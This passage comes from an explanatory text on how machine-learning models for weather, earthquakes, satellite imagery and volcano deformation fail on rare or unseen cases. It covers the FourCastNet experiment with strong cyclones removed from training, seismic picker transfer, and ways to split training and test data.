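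For logistic regression, changing the location was a stronger test than changing the size. The model has 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 weights, more than the number of examples, and neighbouring pixels have similar values, so many different sets of weights can fit the data. Most of the weights the model learned probably reflected coincidences in the record. Enlarging the region kept the target and the moments the same, so many of these coincidences remained, whereas moving the target changed them.

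A change to the task can expose a cue only if it disturbs whatever produced the cue, so a pixel that passes one test, or even all three, may still be spurious. A marked pixel also does not prove that the model's answers depend on a false relation. The checkerboard, for example, is a known by-product of the way such networks shorten their inputs, and it may reflect how the map is computed more than how the model makes its predictions.

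The researchers conclude that the three changes together revealed every spurious pixel in the rain example. They judged this by their own knowledge of the weather, which suggests that a place should matter less the further it is from the target, and that places to the west should matter slightly more because the wind mostly blows from there. This standard is rough but reasonable for a simple task.

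The threshold did worse on a second task, predicting the water level at one point in a river from the levels at 30 pixels along it 48 hours earlier. Here the change was to move the target along the river, on the assumption that the important pixels would move the same distance. The test wrongly marked many distant pixels in a neural network's map, probably because two tiny values can differ by a factor of three even when neither matters. It also seems to have wrongly marked a pixel just upstream of the target, perhaps because the water's speed varies along the river. Comparing the maps by eye gave better results.

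The variant-task test identifies doubtful relations but does not remove them. In the rain example, a builder could drop the logistic regression, extend the input region so that its edge lies far from the target, and rerun the test.

### What carries over from photographs

The basic experiment used on bird photographs also applies to geophysical data. It changes the suspected cue, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the model's answer changes. It still needs a control, because moving a building or adding a pulse creates unusual inputs, just as pasting a bird onto a new background does. Fixes that vary the cue during training also apply, as the swapped streets and shifted waveforms show.

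Holding everything else fixed is much harder when the inputs are physical variables, because they affect one another. Warm air dries the soil and dry soil warms the air, whereas the forest behind a gull does not alter the gull. *Causal deep learning models for studying the Earth system* (Tesch, Kollet and Garcke, 2023) discusses this problem for soil moisture and rain. A model trained to predict rain from soil moisture learns how the two vary together in the record, not how rain would change if someone watered the soil.

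The difference can be large. Suppose that rain follows on 60% of days in wet weather and 20% of days in dry weather, whatever the state of the soil. Suppose also that the two kinds of weather are equally common, and that the soil is moist on 80% of wet-weather days and 20% of dry-weather days. The chance of rain after moist soil is then

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%,

and after dry soil it is 28%. Soil moisture appears to raise the chance of rain by 24 points, although in this example it has no effect at all. If the model also receives the type of weather as an input, the difference disappears.

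But adding every available variable can hide a real effect. Moist soil can affect rain by putting water vapour into the air. If a model receives both soil moisture and vapour, soil moisture may add nothing to its predictions, because the vapour already carries the effect. In Tesch and colleagues' method, the additional inputs must block every route that links soil moisture and rain without one causing the other, and none may lie on the route from soil moisture to rain. Choosing them requires a diagram of which variables affect which. The builder need not know how strong the effects are, or even whether they are positive or negative, but a missing arrow can make the result wrong. Tesch and colleagues acknowledge that, for the Earth system, the available variables may meet these conditions only approximately.

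The second difficulty is that the core feature may be unknown. Any annotator can outline a bird, but it is still unclear whether wetter soil leads to more or less rain. The tester then has to rely on partial knowledge, such as the direction of a response or the fact that an earthquake does not depend on where a program cuts the record. A relation that passes such tests may still be spurious. Rejecting every unfamiliar relation could also discard real ones. Tesch and colleagues (2021) cite a study in which importance maps revealed a previously unreported precursor of one type of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

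## Regions and extreme events missing from geophysical records

Someone training a bird classifier can photograph more waterbirds on land or paste a gull into a forest scene, but nobody can collect data on a hurricane stronger than any on record, or past earthquake recordings from a coast that never had a seismometer. Reweighting does not help either, since there are no examples to weight. The developer therefore needs to know whether a model can work out the missing case from the cases it has seen. One way to check is to leave a kind of event that the record does contain out of the training data, then test the model on it.

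### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network for weather forecasting from 2022. FourCastNet reads 20 variables that describe the global atmosphere, predicts their values six hours later, and feeds each prediction back in to reach further ahead. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The researchers measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the lowest air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower means stronger. They made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

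| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | The 25% of the record in which pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, roughly Category 3 to 5 |
| Random removal | Another 25%, matched by season, with every Category 3 to 5 storm left in |
| No strong Pacific storms | Times with such pressures in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Times with such pressures in the tropical North Atlantic |

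They trained five copies of the network on each set, which took about a week per copy on four graphics processors. They then forecast the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different initial states for each storm. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which leaves out some storms that actually reached Category 5.

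The effect was clearest for Hurricane Lee in September 2023. When the training data included the full record or had samples removed at random, almost all of the 255 forecasts predicted pressures below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When the training data had no strong storms, every forecast had Lee weakening from the start and then slowly regaining strength. In a later summary, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the lowest pressure in these forecasts as 980 hPa, compared with 960 hPa in ERA5.

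The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the network trained without strong storms deepened it for about a day, then nearly stopped just below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, the network predicted weakening, as if pulling the storm back towards strengths found in its training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

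The random-removal set rules out a simple shortage of data as the explanation. It was just as small and had the same mix of seasons, yet the network trained on it forecast about as well as the one trained on the full record. Both networks still produced storms that were somewhat too weak, so including strong storms in the training data does not guarantee accurate forecasts of their peaks.

Agreement among many forecasts, which forecasters often take as a sign of confidence, reveals little about a gap in the training data that all the models share. For Lee, all 255 forecasts from the network trained without strong storms predicted weakening, and all were wrong. The network's five copies had been trained on the same incomplete record.

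### Why the global scores looked normal

The networks trained on the full record, the record with random data removed, and the record without strong storms had similar errors for worldwide weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the tracks of strong storms about equally well, because a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

A rough calculation shows how little one storm affects a global score. A circle of radius 200 km covers 0.025% of the Earth's surface. Suppose the typical pressure error elsewhere is 3 hPa, and the forecast is wrong by 20 hPa over the whole circle. The root mean squared error is then

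√(0.99975 × 3² + 0.00025 × 20²) = 3.02 hPa,

compared with 3.00 hPa without the storm. Averaging over days with no strong storm shrinks the difference further. The Waterbirds average hid a failed group in the same way, but there the group was 1.2% of the images, about fifty times this share.

Sun and colleagues put the failure down mainly to the missing examples, rather than to the network not having learned the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, away from the surface, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air. Forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, to a similar degree whether the network was trained on the full record or on the set without strong storms. Adding the balance to the training loss might make forecasts more realistic, but the network trained on the full record forecast strong storms fairly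 well without it.

### Strong storms from another ocean

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often go that low, but these examples did not help the network. In the tropics, wind speed rises clearly as pressure falls, while in the middle latitudes low pressure often comes with light winds. The two kinds of storm also draw their energy from different sources. Checking that each variable stays within its training range would therefore have missed this gap, because the training set lacked the combination of pressure, wind and place found in strong tropical storms.

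Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean, either the Pacific or the Atlantic, predicted that every Category 5 test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the network trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on the full record. The researchers found the transfer between oceans surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so the network could have learned to associate strong storms with particular places.

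The repair was only partial, and the two tests differ in difficulty. Of the samples the researchers removed to make the set without strong storms, about 51% came from the Western Pacific and about 9% from the North Atlantic. The network tested on the Atlantic was therefore trained on most of the strong storms, while the one tested on the Pacific was trained on only about half. Both did worse than the network trained on the full record, which may be due to having fewer examples as well as to the change of ocean.

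How far this applies to newer weather models is uncertain. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure, because most of these models also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from past states. They cite DeMaria and colleagues, who found FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts comparable to those of newer models. In a later summary, Sun and colleagues mention that other models can forecast extreme rainfall unprecedented in one region if similar rain is common elsewhere, which agrees with the result across oceans.

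Other findings are more encouraging. Rackow and colleagues found that short-term forecasts held up fairly well in a changed climate, and Hakim and Masanam found sensible responses to local disturbances unlike anything in the training data. Both results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a warmer average day and a moderate disturbance are much closer to the record than a storm three categories stronger than any tropical storm in it. Cases outside the training data vary greatly in difficulty, so success on one is weak evidence about another.

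One proposed remedy is to simulate the missing storms with a physical model and add them to the training data. Strong storms are rare in simulations too, so the program would keep restarting the runs that seem to be heading towards one, and a fast neural network could help pick those runs. Sun and colleagues consider this more promising than using a generative model, because nobody has shown that generative models can produce realistic extremes beyond those they were trained on.

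### Earthquakes from another region, and from further away

Phase pickers, the networks that time the arrival of earthquake waves, also transfer well between some kinds of data and badly between others. *Which picker fits my data?* trained six pickers on each of eight datasets and tested them on the others. The scores below are AUCs for distinguishing earthquakes from noise, where 0.5 is chance. GEOFON and NEIC contain mostly distant earthquakes, often thousands of kilometres away, and the regional datasets contain closer ones.

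| Training data | Test data | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One regional dataset | Another regional dataset | 0.93 to 0.95 on average for the four best pickers |
| GEOFON | GEOFON | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| A regional dataset | GEOFON | 0.75 at most |
| A regional dataset, with the recordings resampled | GEOFON | 0.91 at best |
| NEIC | GEOFON | 0.92 at best |

The first row excludes two regional datasets that produced weaker pickers, one small and one with inaccurate arrival times. Moving to a new region affected timing more than detection. The share of arrivals mistimed by more than 0.45 seconds often rose to 10%, even on datasets where detection stayed good. Inconsistent labels may explain some of these errors. Pickers trained on NEIC were consistently early on GEOFON, and those trained on GEOFON were late on NEIC, so the two agencies probably mark arrivals differently.

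Distant earthquakes were hard for pickers mainly because their waves have lower frequencies. A picker receives a sequence of readings without their times, so a wave that repeats once a second looks five times as fast if the recording is supplied at 20 readings per second instead of 100. Resampling in this way raised the best detection score from 0.75 or less to 0.91 without retraining. In most cases, though, more than 20% of the P-wave times were still wrong by over 1.5 seconds. Choosing the sampling rate also required labelled recordings of distant earthquakes, which would have to be made where none exist.

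Collecting recordings from the missing distances is a more thorough repair. PhaseNet learned from recordings made within 140 km of the earthquake. In *Picking Regional Seismic Phase Arrival Times with Deep Learning*, Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025) trained a similar network, SKYNET, on 1.5 million recordings made roughly 110 to 2,200 km away. For an earthquake off northern California, nearly 300 km from the closest station, SKYNET found 10 P arrivals and 8 S arrivals, while PhaseNet found 3 P arrivals and no S arrivals. However, PhaseNet did better at stations close to another earthquake.

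These comparisons cover only a few earthquakes, and the new data may not explain all of the improvement, because SKYNET also has more layers and processes 300 seconds at a time instead of 30. SKYNET still marked some S waves late for an earthquake 607 km beneath Brazil, possibly because the training data contain few very deep earthquakes.

More recordings of the same kind would probably not have closed that gap. In the 2021 comparison, pickers trained on the largest dataset, from Southern California, often transferred less well than those trained on smaller, more varied ones. Where real recordings are lacking, *Earthquake phase picking in out-of-distribution data conditions* (Jiang, de Laat and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating earthquakes along with a station's instrument and background noise, then training a picker further on the simulated recordings. The conference abstract reports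 no test of the method.

### Satellite models across landscapes

Some types of landscape may be scarce in the training data for satellite models. In *FairRSFM*, Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026) used each image's coordinates to assign it to one of six broad landscape groups. They kept three large pretrained satellite models fixed and trained only a small network on top of each. The table compares groups with at least 100 test images on two tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100 and weight each class equally, but the two tasks' scores measure different things.

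| Pretrained model | Land cover: seasonal forest | Land cover: grassland and scrub | Crops: grassland and scrub | Crops: dry land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 59.7 | 46.0 | 28.6 | 18.5 |
| SatMAE | 52.1 | 41.3 | 27.5 | 18.1 |
| DOFA | 47.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |

All three models show similar gaps. On both tasks, the weaker group had fewer training images, and in the crop data dry land made up 358 of 3,000. The groups' different mixtures of classes may also explain part of each gap, because some classes are harder than others.

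A third dataset, m-EuroSAT, gives weaker evidence. Prithvi-EO-2.0 scored 91.0 overall and 83.7 on the worst group, but all three groups averaged below 91.0. This can happen because each group's score gives full weight to classes that are rare in that group. The smallest group also has only 25 test images, so an accuracy of about 80% there would be uncertain by about 16 points either way.

No repair worked best in every case. Removing the feature directions that separate landscapes raised Prithvi-EO-2.0's worst-group score on land cover from 46.1 to 50.3, but lowered it from 33.8 to 30.6 on a global mapping task. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the landscape may be useful evidence for mapping. Group DRO raised the worst-group score on the mapping task to 37.2.

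Fixed groups can miss a cluster of errors that covers only part of a landscape. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEOBS*, measure clustering directly. They take all the test images around a point, divide the area into squares, rings or sectors, and compare the share of correct answers in each part with the share in the whole area. If the model is right on a share p of the whole area and a share q of one part, that part contributes

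p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

weighted by its number of images. Suppose a model is right on 80% of an area. If it is right on 80% of each half, the score is zero. If it is right on 95% of one half and 65% of the other, the score is 0.10.

Accuracy does not reveal this kind of bias. On EuroSAT, a set of European land-cover images, the satellite models CROMA and SatMAE reached 97.4% and 74.3% accuracy after further training, but CROMA's errors were more clustered on all of these measures. A poor model can also get a low score. On another dataset, GPT-4o's errors were much less clustered than CROMA's, but it was right only 5.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues also leave out areas where a model is always right or always wrong, because the score can become infinite there. A region where the model always fails could therefore be missing from the result, so the score should be reported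 with a map of accuracy.

### Volcanoes that rarely move

When magma moves beneath a volcano, the ground may rise or sink. Comparing two satellite radar images taken at different times can reveal this movement, and the resulting map is called an *interferogram*. Changes in the air between the two dates also alter the radar signal, and can look like ground movement or hide it.

Anantrasirichai, Biggs and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning approach to detecting volcano deformation from satellite imagery*, describe a collection of 30,249 interferograms from about 900 volcanoes. Only 42 show deformation, and those come from four volcanoes. A model that labeled every image "no deformation" would be right 99.86% of the time. Rotating and flipping the 42 images adds images but no new volcanoes, so a network trained on them may learn features specific to those four.

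They therefore built artificial interferograms from three components, with 10,000 examples of each:

1. **Ground movement.** Physical formulas give the movement caused by a swelling magma chamber, a sheet of magma or an earthquake, and the program picks the depth, size and direction at random.
2. **Layered air.** Weather data from 100 volcanoes supply the delays that follow the shape of the terrain.
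3. **Turbulent air.** Random patterns imitate the way in which nearby points in real interferograms have similar delays.

Images labelled "deformation" combine deformation with two kinds of atmospheric pattern, and the other images combine only the two atmospheric patterns. Because both classes contain the same kinds of atmospheric pattern, the network cannot use their presence to tell the classes apart.

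The published ranges for the random settings include signals too faint to detect. For a small magma chamber in typical rock, the ground directly above rises by about 0.75 × volume change / (π × depth²). An added volume of 10 million cubic metres at a depth of 5 km gives 9.5 cm. The weakest combination in the ranges, 100,000 cubic metres at 10 km, gives 0.24 mm, while the simulated turbulence alone typically varies by 2 to 3 mm. Such faint cases will act as label errors unless a builder who copies the method discards them.

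A network trained on the artificial images did better than one trained only on real interferograms, but the formulas simplify nature by treating the ground as uniform and the turbulence as the same in every direction. The researchers therefore had an expert check the network's alarms, and retrained it on the artificial images and selected real ones. This brought its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, to 82%. Correcting the flagged images for atmospheric effects raised precision to 100%. These corrections take too long to apply to every image but are practical for the few the network flags.

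When positives are this rare, good precision requires very few false alarms. If a network found all 42 images that show deformation but also flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 302 false alarms and its precision would be 12%. For a precision of 82%, it could flag only about nine of the others, or 0.03%. Precision does not count missed volcanoes, though, so a network that raised one correct alarm and missed everything else would score 100%.

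### How to split the data

A random split inflates scores on all these data, as it does with camera traps, because samples from nearby places or times resemble each other. Weather records six hours apart can show the same hurricane, so the test set would include storms that are also in the training set.

Earthquake data have the same problem because many stations record each earthquake. If an earthquake has k recordings and a random 80% of all recordings go into training, the chance that a test recording's earthquake is absent from training is about 0.2^(k−1). That chance is 20% with two recordings and 4% with three. One Italian dataset in the picker comparison averages 21 recordings per earthquake, which makes the chance practically zero.

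Keeping all recordings of an earthquake together solves that problem, but the test stations may still appear in the training data. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza trained on older earthquakes and tested on 18,742 from 2021 and 2022. Of their 4,071 stations, 49 appear only in the test set. Their scores are therefore good evidence of performance on future earthquakes at existing stations, but weaker evidence of performance at new stations. To test on new earthquakes and new stations together, a builder can set aside 20% of each and test only on recordings of the reserved earthquakes from the reserved stations. If the recordings are spread evenly, 64% are used for training, 4% for testing, and 32% go unused.

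When map data are split by region, the training and test regions also need a gap between them. In the turbulence formula for interferograms, the correlation between two points is e^(−distance / L), where L is around 10 km. Points 5 km apart have a correlation of 0.61, and points 30 km apart have a correlation of 0.05. A gap of about three times L therefore removes most of the similarity due to turbulence, though rock type or climate may stay similar over much longer distances.

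| Split | What is new in the test | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual samples | The same events and places |
| By event | Whole earthquakes or storms | Stations and regions |
| By station or volcano | Sites | Events recorded at several sites, and the wider region |
| By region, with a gap | Terrain and local conditions | Kinds of event that occur in both regions |
| By date | A later period | Places and typical strengths |
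| By strength | Events stronger than any in training | Places and instruments |

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the model will be used. A model that fills gaps between existing stations does not need to work on another continent, and testing it there would understate how well it does its job. For the volcanoes, the useful test holds out one whole volcano at a time and keeps interferograms that share a radar image on the same side of the split, since they share the atmospheric effects in that image. But four volcanoes give only four independent trials, and a method that detects half of all deforming volcanoes would find all four about 6% of the time.

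The cyclone experiment shows why splitting data by date may not be enough to test a model on extremes. Sun and colleagues tested every network on later years, and the one trained on the full record did fairly well because earlier decades contained similar storms. The failure appeared only when they removed the strong storms from training. Someone building a smaller model for floods or earthquakes can run the same test by training one version without the strongest 5% of events and another without an equal number of weaker ones. If only the first version fails on the strongest events, the builder should not trust the final model's predictions for events stronger than any in the record.
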